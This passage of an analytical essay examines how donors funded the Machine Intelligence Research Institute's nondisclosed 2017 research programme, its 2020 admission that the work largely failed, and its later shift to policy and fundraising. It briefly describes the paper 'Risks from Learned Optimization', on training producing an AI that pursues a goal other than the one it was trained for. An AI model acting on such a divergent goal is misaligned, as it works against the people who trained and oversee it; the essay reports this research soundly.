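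The fund's list of awards from its first round, in late 2019, includes no general grant to MIRI. The list left out grants that a recommender had vetoed, so this doesn't prove that everyone turned MIRI down. MIRI's *May 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported $340,000 from the fund, Tallinn and McCaleb. The list for late 2020 includes $543,000 from Tallinn, but MIRI (2020) reported the award as $563,000 and its total from the fund for the year as $903,000. The fund had warned that it might add grants to the list later, which could explain the extra $20,000. The fund published its method and the amounts, but not the recommenders' reasons for supporting MIRI, and only two of the six recommenders agreed to be named.

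### Two gifts of cryptocurrency

In May 2021, five months after MIRI reported that its private research had largely failed, it received its two largest gifts yet from individuals. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who had given $1.01 million in 2017, donated 3,001 MKR tokens, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, surprised MIRI with a gift worth $4,378,159. He had already given more than $1 million.

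The details come from MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), which doesn't give either donor's reasons. The timing suggests the donors were not paying for the 2017 research directions in particular. They may have trusted MIRI's people to find something better, or valued its other work.

The anonymous donor's one condition was that MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million or so available in 2025. The cap limited how fast MIRI could spend the money but did not tie it to research results. A funder who makes a new grant every year or two can stop when the work disappoints. This donor had given everything at the start, so MIRI could count on an amount equal to about a third of its 2020 spending in each of the next four years.

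### What funders used instead of the research

The funders who gave reasons relied most on past published work. Such work has the great advantage that outsiders can check it. Anyone who doubted Habryka's opinion of logical induction, for example, could read the paper. Past work can show that a team is capable of good research, but not that its current project is going well. The 2017 directions also required different skills, such as building a large software system, and a philosophy journal's approval of a decision theory paper is little evidence of those. MIRI warned in December 2020 that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

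Personal acquaintance gave funders information that papers leave out. Somebody who works near a research group can notice whether its staff are honest and answer hard questions, and whether the office is well run. Habryka's praise for the operations team was this kind of evidence, and he was well placed to give it. But knowing the people in a private programme isn't enough to know what their research contains, and friendship can make acquaintances judge it too generously.

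In such a small community, the people who knew MIRI best often had other ties to it. Habryka disclosed in his 2019 report that he was technically an employee of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops for programmers with MIRI. Andrew Critch, a recommender in the first S-Process round, had worked at MIRI. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Eric Rogstad, a recommender in both rounds, as having given a total of $120,440. A recommender who has already given MIRI a lot of money is not neutral, but none of these ties is improper, and people may donate to a group because they have thought hard about it.

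Insider review is the only substitute for publication that examines the withheld results directly. A competent reader can check whether a theorem is proved, whether a program runs and whether the researchers have any results at all. Christiano and Dewey did this for logical induction. A funder can still go wrong by choosing a reader without the right background, or by letting MIRI pick one who already shares its outlook. Experts had disagreed even about MIRI's published papers, so one favourable verdict without reasons would not have settled much. But it would have been better evidence than any that MIRI's funders cited for these grants.

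Funders also deferred to one another, which saves effort and is sensible when another funder has more time or expertise. Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to supply $1.46 million of the 2020 grant through a partnership with Open Philanthropy, which later ended the partnership and found the money elsewhere. If Delo trusted Open Philanthropy to investigate MIRI, he didn't need to do it himself. But the trusted funder may be deferring to somebody else, or may have looked less closely than its followers think, as Open Philanthropy had warned. It may also have reasons for giving that don't apply to other funders, such as Open Philanthropy's wish in 2016 to thank MIRI's staff for their time.

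### Counting the same conversation four times

The strength of a long list of supporters as evidence depends on how the supporters reached their opinions. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that a secretive group is productive, and that a funder is twice as likely to endorse a productive group as an unproductive one. The odds start at 3 to 7, and each independent endorsement doubles them, so four raise them to 48 to 7, a probability of about 87%.

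Now suppose that all four funders got their opinion from the same dinner with one of the group's researchers and passed it on without adding their own judgment. Their four endorsements are then no stronger evidence than one. The odds rise only to 6 to 7, or about 46%, and a donor who counts all four as independent will be far too confident. Real cases usually fall between these extremes, because four people at the same dinner may notice different weaknesses.

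Several people had roles at more than one of MIRI's funders. Beckstead led Open Philanthropy's investigation in 2016 and then relied on Open Philanthropy's write-ups when he gave MIRI the Long-Term Future Fund's money. Habryka helped run that fund and was a recommender in both S-Process rounds. Alex Zhu was also a recommender in the late 2019 round, as Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) records, and he stayed with the Long-Term Future Fund until early 2020. Critch had founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which gave MIRI $600,000 in 2019 and $300,000 in 2020. Open Philanthropy did not name its committee's outside advisers, so donors couldn't tell whether any of them also advised or managed the other funds.

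The support could even become circular. In April 2019 Habryka gave Tallinn's backing of MIRI as one reason to fund it. In late 2020 Tallinn gave MIRI more than half a million dollars through a process in which Habryka was one of six advisers. The fund did not publish which advisers had favoured MIRI, and Habryka may not have been one of them. Still, the two grants were not fully independent votes of confidence, because each man could draw on the other's judgment of MIRI.

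This doesn't prove that MIRI's funders all relied on the same few conversations. The funders could have made it easier to tell how independent their opinions were by saying what they were based on. "I have spent ten hours with the research team" and "I trust Open Philanthropy" can both be honest reasons for a grant, but a reader shouldn't count the second as evidence separate from Open Philanthropy's own judgment.

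### Conditions and access

Nearly all of this money was for general support, which MIRI could spend as it thought best. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the 2019 grant lists the activities MIRI planned, such as alignment research, workshops and internships. In explaining its 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy mentioned no milestones, reporting requirements or conditions for continued payment. The Long-Term Future Fund published none for its grants to MIRI either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund marked MIRI's award as general support, although it listed grants to the Topos Institute as conditional. Funders may have agreed on terms with MIRI privately, but none are on record.

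In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to pay a few technically skilled people while they retrained for alignment work. MIRI reported that it had made two awards that year, totaling $54,000, and that one recipient had since become a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Donors could therefore learn more about the results of the $54,000 than about the results of the millions that Open Philanthropy gave for general support.

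It is not publicly known whether any funder read the withheld research. MIRI's submission to Open Philanthropy's committee could have included technical notes, or only a budget and a summary of plans. Committee members and recommenders may also have heard a lot in private. If so, they could have said so without revealing the research, for example by writing that two of them had read notes from the private programme and one thought it promising. Open Philanthropy had been this open about logical induction in 2016, and Larks had since suggested that major donors do something similar. No funder published such a statement, which suggests that none had carried out a formal review.

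## December 2020: MIRI reports that the research had largely failed

No funder had published an assessment of the withheld research, so donors had to rely on MIRI's own reports on its progress. MIRI discussed the 2017 research directions in three annual updates. It was very excited about them in the first, but by the third its leaders had given up on them as their main project.

### Three annual updates

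In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new directions "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations. It also said the work was going significantly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. Both remarks could be true, but MIRI hadn't published its expectations, so readers couldn't tell what either meant in practice.

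MIRI's tax return for 2018, filed in November 2019, left out the caveat about slowness. The return, reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, uses nearly the same words of praise but applies them to all of MIRI's research. Few donors look for a research assessment in a tax form, so the return probably misled hardly anyone.

The second update came a few weeks later, in an appeal to donors for $1 million (MIRI 2019). In it, Soares wrote that progress on the new directions in 2019 had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week than the week before. He said that he and his colleagues would get stuck, stare at the difficulty for hours, and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. As an example, he described noticing that order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked, was the right tool for three problems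 that had looked unrelated, though he didn't say what the problems were.

Soares had expected exciting results sooner, so he was disappointed that so much time had gone into clearing up his own confusion. He pointed out that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. He still thought MIRI was on a productive track and would have results it was more excited about "before too long". MIRI's research team was about to reach 20 people, and it accordingly planned to add around ten more by the end of 2021.

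A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He also described its aim a little more plainly than he had in 2018. MIRI had been trying to develop practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent or similar methods. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong.

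He said he had lost hope partly because the research was moving too slowly. He thought somebody might build an AI as generally capable as people before anyone knew how to align it, so it was better to drop a project that would not be ready in time and look for one that had a real chance.

MIRI was open about the failure. It stated it in the first sentence of a summary for LessWrong, although it began the full update with the pandemic and referred first to "limited progress". In the full update, MIRI correctly noted that it had reported steady progress and disappointing concrete results in December 2019, but it omitted that Soares had also predicted better results soon.

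### What changed at MIRI

Some of the staff who had worked on the 2017 directions left, because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others stayed to try to rescue the research, and a third group moved on to different experiments. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, but trying to rescue the research would take time away from looking for a better plan. According to Larks, most of the engineers had left by the end of 2021.

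MIRI had no new plan yet. It thought it might house several approaches to alignment and let the researchers learn from one another, or commit to a single new approach after exploring for a while. It might also reuse parts of the 2017 theory in another form. It did not expect to take up approaches popular elsewhere, since its leaders remained pessimistic about most of those too.

Outsiders found it hard to tell which research had failed. Larks had just published the 2020 review of AI safety organisations when the news came, and added a note describing the abandoned work as agent foundations research. Someone else started a forum discussion on the premise that MIRI was giving up its approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee explained that MIRI was cutting back only the directions it had begun in 2017 and was continuing its older programme. Both readers followed the field closely, but they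 had seen so little of the private programme that they couldn't easily distinguish it from the public one.

MIRI also described how it came to change its mind. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, it moved much of its work to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. They reported that coordination and research felt faster, with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction. The biggest of these changes was the decision to move away from the 2017 directions.

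In 2018 Soares had cited closed retreats as evidence that researchers think more freely when nothing they say will be shared outside the group. In 2020 MIRI again praised small retreats for their unusually productive conversations, but it credited their novelty, their short length and perhaps something about the setting that it could reproduce every day, and didn't mention secrecy. Its research was nondisclosed by default both before and after the move to the countryside, so secrecy can't explain why work seemed to improve there. The researchers were judging their own productivity, though, and moving house with their colleagues in a frightening year may have affected their judgment. If their impression was right, some of the benefit that Soares had attributed to secrecy may have come from living quietly among colleagues.

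### Garrabrant's grades

Besides these updates, donors had Garrabrant's graded predictions for 2018. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists them alongside the grades for earlier years, when Soares had made the forecasts. On the scale, 3 means modest progress and 5, the highest grade, means sizable progress.

| Area | 2015 grade | 2016 grade | 2017 grade | 2018 forecast | 2018 grade |
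|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models (how an agent can model a world larger than itself) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (how to build an agent that can be trusted with a task) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (how to keep the parts of an AI from working against one another) | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |

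The grades depend on the importance of a year's best results, so one large result counts for more than many small ones. Embedded world-models received a 5 for 2016, the year of logical induction. By that standard, 2018 was a weak year for MIRI's public research, with no area graded above 2.

The forecasts and grades leave out research that MIRI didn't expect to make public in the near future. They therefore mainly measure the older programme and provide very little information about the 2017 directions, which MIRI's leaders were most excited about but meant to keep private in detail for a long time. Donors had no other public measure of MIRI's research.

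The scoring rule supports MIRI's warning that unexpected secrecy had made the grades a poor guide to its overall progress. If the year's best result would have earned a 3 but MIRI kept it private, the grade would fall to that of the next best result. Small decisions about dates also affected the grades. In Garrabrant's opinion, one result on embedded world-models was worth a 2. It was a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that nobody can manipulate the probabilities by choosing which proofs to reveal. MIRI wrote it up in 2018 but counted it towards 2017, when the researcher had found it. Otherwise the area's grade for 2018 would have been at least 2.

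The forecasts had also been well off before. For 2016, Soares had predicted a 1 for research on how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, which earned a 4, and a 3 for research on making systems tolerate errors, which earned a 1. MIRI itself pointed out that its new categories hid these mistakes by merging areas where it had been too pessimistic with areas where it had been too optimistic. The results for 2018 don't look unusual next to misses of two and three points. They could reflect disappointing research, extra secrecy or ordinary forecasting error.

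MIRI had a good reason not to forecast its public results for 2019, since it was unsure what it would disclose. But it could still have forecast its overall progress, including the private research, on a scale from 1 to 5 without revealing anything about how to build an AI. Outsiders would have had to trust the grade at the end of the year, but they could at least have compared it with a dated forecast. When Soares wrote that progress was "slower than expected", they would have known what he had expected.

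### About $17 million

MIRI reported spending just over $3.75 million in 2018, around $6 million in 2019 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, or about $17 million in three years. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show a slightly higher total of $17.4 million. The two sources treat some costs differently. For example, MIRI's figure for 2018 includes the full cost of renovating its new office, which the tax filing spreads over several years.

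Not all of this paid for the research that failed, and MIRI never published the share that did. Its 2018 return combines the existing agenda and the new directions from 2017 in a single research entry of $2.56 million, about 70% of that year's spending. In 2020, MIRI described the new directions as its largest focus of the past few years. If they accounted for half of all spending from 2018 to 2020, including their share of rent and administration, they cost about $8.6 million. If they accounted for three quarters, they cost about $13 million. A breakdown would have shown donors which estimate was closer without revealing any of the research.

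The filings are more useful for checking whether anyone was getting rich from the secrecy. In 2019 MIRI paid Soares $128,290 and Yudkowsky $147,697, not counting benefits. Its highest-paid employee was Kmett, the Haskell developer, at $428,513. Soares and Yudkowsky led the private programme and could most easily have misled donors about it, but they were paid much less than an engineer they had recruited. These salaries don't fit Larks's worry that charlatans would take advantage of donors who fund secret work.

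### What MIRI published in the same years

MIRI continued its public research alongside the private programme. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) describes how training can produce an AI that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one it was trained for. In a loosely similar way, evolution selected people for having descendants but produced people who want many other things. Garrabrant considered the paper as important as *Embedded Agency* in explaining the central difficulties of alignment, and MIRI was very happy with the research the paper had prompted elsewhere.

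MIRI called Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work of 2020. Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant published that year, are a mathematical way to describe an agent without assuming where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you are considering.

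MIRI also released many smaller pieces of work. Demski wrote several essays on probability and decision-making, and Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Kosoy and Appel published "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators" in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. This appears to be the finished version of "Optimal Predictors", the draft that had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016.

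The list is respectable, and a donor could reasonably think it justified a good part of the $17 million. But MIRI's full-time staff didn't do all of the work. Hubinger was an intern when he worked on "Risks from Learned Optimization", and three of his four co-authors were from outside MIRI. Kosoy was a research associate. Much of the best-known public work therefore came from people who worked outside the programme that MIRI was hiring engineers for.

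The evidence doesn't show that the public research succeeded because it was public, or that the private research failed because it was private. MIRI's 2017 directions were an ambitious attempt to replace the foundations of modern AI, and they would probably have failed in public too. Nor has anyone shown that the public work on Cartesian frames or infra-Bayesianism will help to align a real system. But publication did let people outside MIRI use the ideas while they were new, as other researchers did with "Risks from Learned Optimization". If the private programme produced something equally useful before it failed, nobody outside MIRI could build on it.

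### How much a self-report is worth

Larks had given little weight to MIRI's statement in 2019 that progress was slower than expected. Larks thought that organisations' reports of their own progress differ mostly because some organisations are more optimistic, or more eager to sell themselves, than others. An analyst who took these reports at face value would send money to the most confident groups and penalise the frank ones.

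This is a good reason not to compare one group's report with another's, but a weaker reason to ignore changes in a single group's reports. Suppose a cheerful group always rates its research three points too high on a ten-point scale. Its 8 may describe worse research than a modest group's 6. But if the cheerful group reports an 8 one year and a 6 the next, something has probably gone wrong, because its cheerfulness hasn't changed. MIRI's reports declined in this way, from progress in line with high expectations in 2018 to slower progress than expected in 2019. A donor who compared the two had a modest warning a year before the failure, even though the second report was optimistic about the future.

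The warning was easy to miss because Soares combined it with a favourable forecast. He had complete access to the research and no obvious wish to deceive, but his forecast still proved wrong within a year. He had based it largely on a feeling of becoming less confused. That feeling may have been accurate, since researchers can steadily improve their understanding of a problem and still be far from solving it.

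This also makes insider review look less reliable as a substitute for publication. An expert who spent a day at MIRI in December 2019 would have met researchers who believed they were on a productive track, and might well have agreed with them. A sceptical visitor might have asked for a result that didn't depend on how the researchers felt, such as a working program or a theorem, but Soares's report mentioned neither.

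News of the failure barely changed Larks's opinion of MIRI, because Larks had never given MIRI much credit for the secret programme. Donors who had given because of MIRI's excitement about the programme had more reason to reconsider.

### Reasons to trust MIRI more, or less

MIRI could have concealed the failure, because nobody outside had read the research and another report of slow but steady progress would have been believable. It had also recruited engineers for the programme and told donors that it was a priority, which usually makes a project harder to stop. Its leaders still stopped it less than four years after it began, and they said publicly that it had largely failed. In doing so, MIRI did better than Larks and one of its own supporters had feared. Larks had warned of talented, reclusive teams that spend years on pointless work, and the supporter had feared learning only after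 five years that MIRI's leaders had long thought the research was doomed.

The timing of the announcement also counts in MIRI's favour. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, because it already had strong support and preferred to make its case to donors once it had firmer plans. It didn't use the admission to win sympathy or ask for money for a fresh start.

Donors learned of the failure only because Soares and Yudkowsky decided to tell them. If the two had been more stubborn, or had stayed hopeful for another three years, the programme would have continued and outsiders would have seen no difference. If MIRI had published its research, somebody else might have noticed the problem first. Charlie Steiner, for instance, had doubted in 2018 that a new kind of model could recognise a cat without being as complicated as a neural network. He could have checked whether MIRI's attempts were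 running into that difficulty. He might have been wrong, but MIRI's leaders would have had to answer him, and donors could have read the answer.

Donors to MIRI's December 2019 appeal have the best grounds for complaint. MIRI told them that it expected better results before long and that hiring more researchers would speed up the work. A year later, it was parting with some of its existing staff. Nothing suggests that MIRI knew this would happen, and it had warned that success over the next few years was likely but far from guaranteed. Still, these donors had no way to check the forecast, and they had already given their money when it proved wrong.

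The admission is good evidence that MIRI's leaders were honest about their research, and a donor who had doubted this should have trusted their later reports more. It is much weaker evidence that they could judge the research well, since they had misjudged it a year earlier. It also did not create any outside check on the next programme. MIRI kept its policy of nondisclosure by default, so a donor in 2021 was in much the same position as a donor in 2018, with somewhat better reason to believe that MIRI would eventually report bad news.

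### What other researchers could learn from it

Soares's three possible causes have different implications for anyone considering similar research. If MIRI carried out a sound plan badly, another team should try it. If the problem was just very hard, a larger team with more time might succeed. If the theory was wrong, others should avoid it. Soares didn't know which it was, and MIRI published nothing that would let anyone else work it out. MIRI didn't say which programs it had written, whether they ran, or why they hadn't done what it wanted.

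In a later comment on a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI employee wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue themselves. As the employee understood it, the research had produced some results, but too slowly to make a difference to humanity's survival. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had reviewed the comment, and it concerned MIRI's past research in general, but it agrees with what Soares wrote in 2020 about working to a deadline.

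On this account, MIRI's judgment that the research had failed depended partly on when it expected advanced AI to arrive. Suppose the 2017 directions would have worked after twenty more years. Someone who expected advanced AI in ten years would call them a failure, while someone who expected it in forty would want to continue. Without technical details, a reader who disagreed with MIRI's forecast couldn't tell whether to disagree about the research too.

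MIRI had some reasons to stay silent. A few of its researchers were still trying to rescue the work, and Soares hadn't ruled out that the theory was sound, in which case it might be dangerous. Writing a clear account of several years of failed research would also have taken a lot of time from people who thought they had little to spare.

Soares's belief that time was short, however, weakens the original case for secrecy. In 2018 he had accepted that there would be less reason to hide the research if advanced AI was close. By 2020 he was giving up on the research partly because he thought there was too little time for it to help. Any danger it posed also had less time to develop. MIRI could at least have described the obstacles in general terms and withheld any part it still considered risky.

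The staff comments about the failure contain no technical detail, and MIRI doesn't appear to have published a technical post-mortem later. A researcher who set out in 2021 to find an alternative to gradient descent could learn that a well-funded team had tried for nearly four years and lost hope, but not which mistakes to avoid.

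## 2021 to 2026: MIRI changes course and returns to donors

After reporting the failure, MIRI began to explain its outlook publicly, but not the research it had withheld. In late 2021 it published a series of long text conversations in which Yudkowsky and Soares argued with outside researchers, including Christiano and OpenAI's Richard Ngo, about how hard alignment would be. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that the situation looked "incredibly grim". From the conversations, readers could follow his reasons and see where other experts thought he was wrong.

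They still learned almost nothing about the 2017 directions. In one discussion, a critic wrote that MIRI had contempt for experimental work and respected only decision theory and logic. A MIRI employee objected that MIRI was pessimistic about most experiments on existing machine learning systems, not contemptuous of experimental work. An outside researcher then listed what someone in the field could see of MIRI. The list included plenty of published mathematics but only one fact about the private agenda, that it involved Haskell programmers. One participant suggested that MIRI's staff might use "experimental" more broadly because they knew of private experiments.

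In April 2022, Yudkowsky published a bleak post, framed partly as an April Fools' joke, about helping humanity to "die with dignity" because it would probably not solve alignment in time. Some readers concluded that MIRI had given up on research. In 2023, MIRI employees replied that the agent foundations team was still working, as was at least one other team dating from 2017. But two of MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, would no longer have said that they regularly spent working hours on a technical research agenda, as both would have in 2020.

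### What MIRI owed its donors

This pessimism led to an argument about the research's donors. After Yudkowsky gave a gloomy podcast interview in February 2023, commenters discussed a donor who had given more than $100,000. One suggested that such a donor could reasonably be angry because, in the commenter's reading, Yudkowsky had realised in 2015 that he had no workable plan for alignment but did not say so until 2022.

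The same commenter did not blame MIRI, reasoning that people have no duty to publish their estimates of extinction risk, that no researcher can promise one more donation will matter, and that MIRI had a clear policy of not sharing information by default. Another commenter disputed the dates, arguing that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a workable plan, so there was no secret to reveal.

The defence is only partly convincing. In its 2018 policy, MIRI warned donors that they wouldn't see most results, but it didn't tell them to expect silence about whether its leaders still believed in the work. A leader's level of hope isn't an information hazard in the way a new algorithm might be. MIRI also shared its hopes when it asked for money in December 2019, so it had some duty to share its doubts. But nothing suggests that Soares was privately gloomier than he said in that appeal.

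### Secrecy in a team of six

MIRI was still withholding ideas in 2023. From September 2022, Soares loosely mentored a group of mostly inexperienced researchers that grew to six people. One member wrote in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) that they could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but had to keep anything Soares told them within the group unless he approved its release.

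The rule was hard to apply because the project's purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing an idea, members had to work out how much of it came from him and which of his other ideas it descended from. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares also kept most of his detailed theories from the group itself, because he thought the theories were close to insights about capabilities and the group was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them.

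Soares worried that his and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers, then to OpenAI, and speed up AI there. Kwa thought there was too little evidence for this. He didn't expect a breakthrough to come all at once, so he would have worked in public and gone private only once the results became impressive. Kwa's colleague Jeremy Gillen found the rules basically reasonable and said he had learned a great deal, but agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment.

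Kwa blamed the disappointing results mainly on the group's inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods and poor communication between them. But he also said he would have left sooner if he had heard Buck Shlegeris's criticisms earlier. Shlegeris had left MIRI by the time he made them. In 2019, while still an employee, he had doubted that outside criticism helped much in such a young field. One conversation proves little, especially as Kwa had already gone part-time, but researchers can rarely say what they lost by hearing a critic late, and Kwa could.

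### Policy and communications come first

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its leaders had mostly lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, while the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted more of it to be empirical and useful to regulators.

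Bourgon reported that in 2021 and 2022 MIRI had continued, on a smaller scale, to support the programmes begun in 2017. He didn't mention the nondisclosure policy or say what would happen to the withheld results. Stewart (2024) didn't mention the policy either in *April 2024 Newsletter*, which summarised MIRI's main developments since the newsletter stopped appearing in July 2022.

MIRI doesn't appear to have repealed the policy or released the results of the 2017 directions since, but the policy has less research to cover. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) described its in-house technical alignment work as "a small amount". An employee wrote that month that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier, but didn't say whether the rule still applied. MIRI could clarify this without revealing any research.

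The reasons for secrecy had also changed. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AI would match people's general abilities, and the median estimate was nine years away. Some of them had concluded from GPT-4 that developers might build a catastrophic AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. If so, keeping such ideas secret would do less to delay the danger. Some secrets could still matter, since an idea might save a developer a year, but MIRI hasn't published an updated argument for keeping the old results private.

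### A quiet year and a large reserve

MIRI's new work was meant for the public, but there was little of it at first. When MIRI published its review of 2024, a reader on LessWrong found links to two governance papers and four media pieces. MIRI replied that this wasn't everything, but agreed that its public output had been "quite small". In another thread that month, *What is MIRI currently doing?*, MIRI explained that changing direction had made the year look quieter from outside. It had been hiring and preparing a book, so this time secret research wasn't the reason for the low output.

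Another reader complained that the review barely described what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should prefer MIRI to other groups. MIRI (2024) conceded that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal the following year. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough to operate for just over two years.

Donors who were unhappy with MIRI probably could have done little about it by withholding money. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, it received about $596,000 in contributions and grants in 2024 and spent $6.5 million. By giving nothing, donors could have withheld at most 9% of that spending. Most of the rest came from savings, including money from the large gifts of 2020 and 2021. At the end of 2024, $6.1 million was still restricted to later use, presumably mostly the last part of the anonymous 2021 gift. In December 2025 MIRI held its first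 fundraiser in six years.

### A request for hours, costs and outcomes

MIRI also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers tend to compare charities by measurable results. One reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. This reader thought that withholding most of the work might be reasonable when raising money from large private donors, but was a poor approach to raising it from the public.

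The critic suggested that for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could say how many hours its staff had worked on them, what class of project they were, whether they were still running and whether they had led to anything. A rival might get a hint from the class of project, or infer that a project was promising if it was still running after five years. But it is hard to see how a rival could use the number of hours.

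Duncan Sabien, who worked at MIRI, replied that the critic was overemphasizing secrecy. MIRI published some lists of outputs and some budget figures. It didn't publish complete ones mainly because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. MIRI was asking for money only from donors willing to fund that. Sabien said that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

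This candid answer spares the second kind of donor some wasted time. But donors who like long shots also need to know how often they succeed. Suppose a group has tried ten projects, and a donor thinks its success rate is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. At a 10% success rate, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. At 1% it is about 90%. If the donor learns only that all ten failed, the chance that the group has the lower rate rises from 50% to about 72%. If the donor learns only that exactly one succeeded, the chance that the group has the higher rate rises to about 81%. The donor could therefore learn a lot from a count of successes and failures, without a description of any project.

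The critic pressed Sabien to say which projects had been great successes, how MIRI knew, and which failures had been reasonable bets at the time. The critic pointed out that other charities also changed their plans or ran very varied projects, and they still had to answer such questions to get money from donors who cared about effectiveness.

Sabien gave his personal opinion of three projects. He called the agent foundations work and MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, slam dunks. The third was an ambitious research push involving many people, which he dated to 2020 and 2021. He thought it had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. He gave no hours or costs for any of the three. He said he couldn't offer an analogy to help outsiders judge future projects, because MIRI meant to try things unlike anything it had done.

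Outsiders can argue with the first two verdicts. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read some of the agent foundations papers and were much less impressed than Sabien, and anyone can read the book. Nobody outside MIRI can say whether the third project was a good bet, because that depends on what its staff knew when they started and how much they spent. Sabien also said that MIRI's staff seemed well calibrated when they told one another how likely a project was to work. That may be true of their private estimates, but MIRI's published research forecasts had sometimes been off by two or three points on a five-point scale.

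### Which research push?

Sabien's dates don't match those of the programme that began in 2017. MIRI said in December 2020 that this programme had largely failed, so it could hardly have been a major new effort in 2021.

Sabien probably meant the same programme, or its last stage. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) says that its leaders had become more pessimistic after pushing further on the 2017 research in 2020. MIRI later referred to the whole programme as a research push. Its account of 2021 and 2022 describes a search for better plans and smaller-scale support for existing research, but no other large project. Sabien may still have meant a separate effort, or an attempt to rescue part of the old one.

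If Sabien did mean the 2017 programme, he and another MIRI employee described its results differently. Sabien said it produced essentially nothing, whereas the other employee had written earlier that MIRI's past research produced some results, but too slowly to matter. They may only have been applying different standards. A dated list of projects would have made clear which research Sabien meant and whether the two accounts conflict.

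### $3.4 million, then $12.9 million

MIRI wanted to raise $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The total of $3.4 million was 57% of the goal, though MIRI called it the best result of any of its fundraisers. Nearly a third of the donors' money arrived on 31 December.

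Two people then gave far more than everyone else combined. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026 to complete the goal, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had also supplied most of the money behind Open Philanthropy's grants.

The shortfall and the later gifts don't show what donors thought of the secret research, because the money was for different work. MIRI planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, and most of that research was now about governance. A donor could love the book and still think nondisclosure had been a disaster, while someone who had admired the private research might see no reason to fund an advertising campaign.

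Since the last appeal, many more people had also become worried about AI, the book had become a bestseller, and cryptocurrency prices had fallen in late 2025, which may have reduced gifts from investors who had supported MIRI when prices were higher. MIRI didn't publish Moskovitz's or the anonymous donor's reasons.

The number of returning donors is slightly more informative. MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the money from donors, and 195 new ones. Even if all 155 had also given in 2018, they would make up less than a quarter of that year's 637 contributors. But any charity loses supporters over seven years, especially if it stops running fundraisers, and MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one.

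The anonymous gift also required some trust. In a forum discussion of such gifts, one commenter argued that charities should name their funders so that the public can spot conflicts of interest. A MIRI employee said Bourgon knew where the money came from and that this was good enough for them. The employee wasn't confident that they could persuade someone who didn't already trust Bourgon and Yudkowsky.

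### Work that anyone can criticise

As of 3 December 2026, none of the latest posts MIRI listed announced a winter fundraiser or a change to the nondisclosure policy. Most were about politics and public opinion, including a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI. The 2025 accounts show the same change in priorities, with outreach spending more than doubling in a year to $3.8 million and research spending falling by 46% to $1.8 million.

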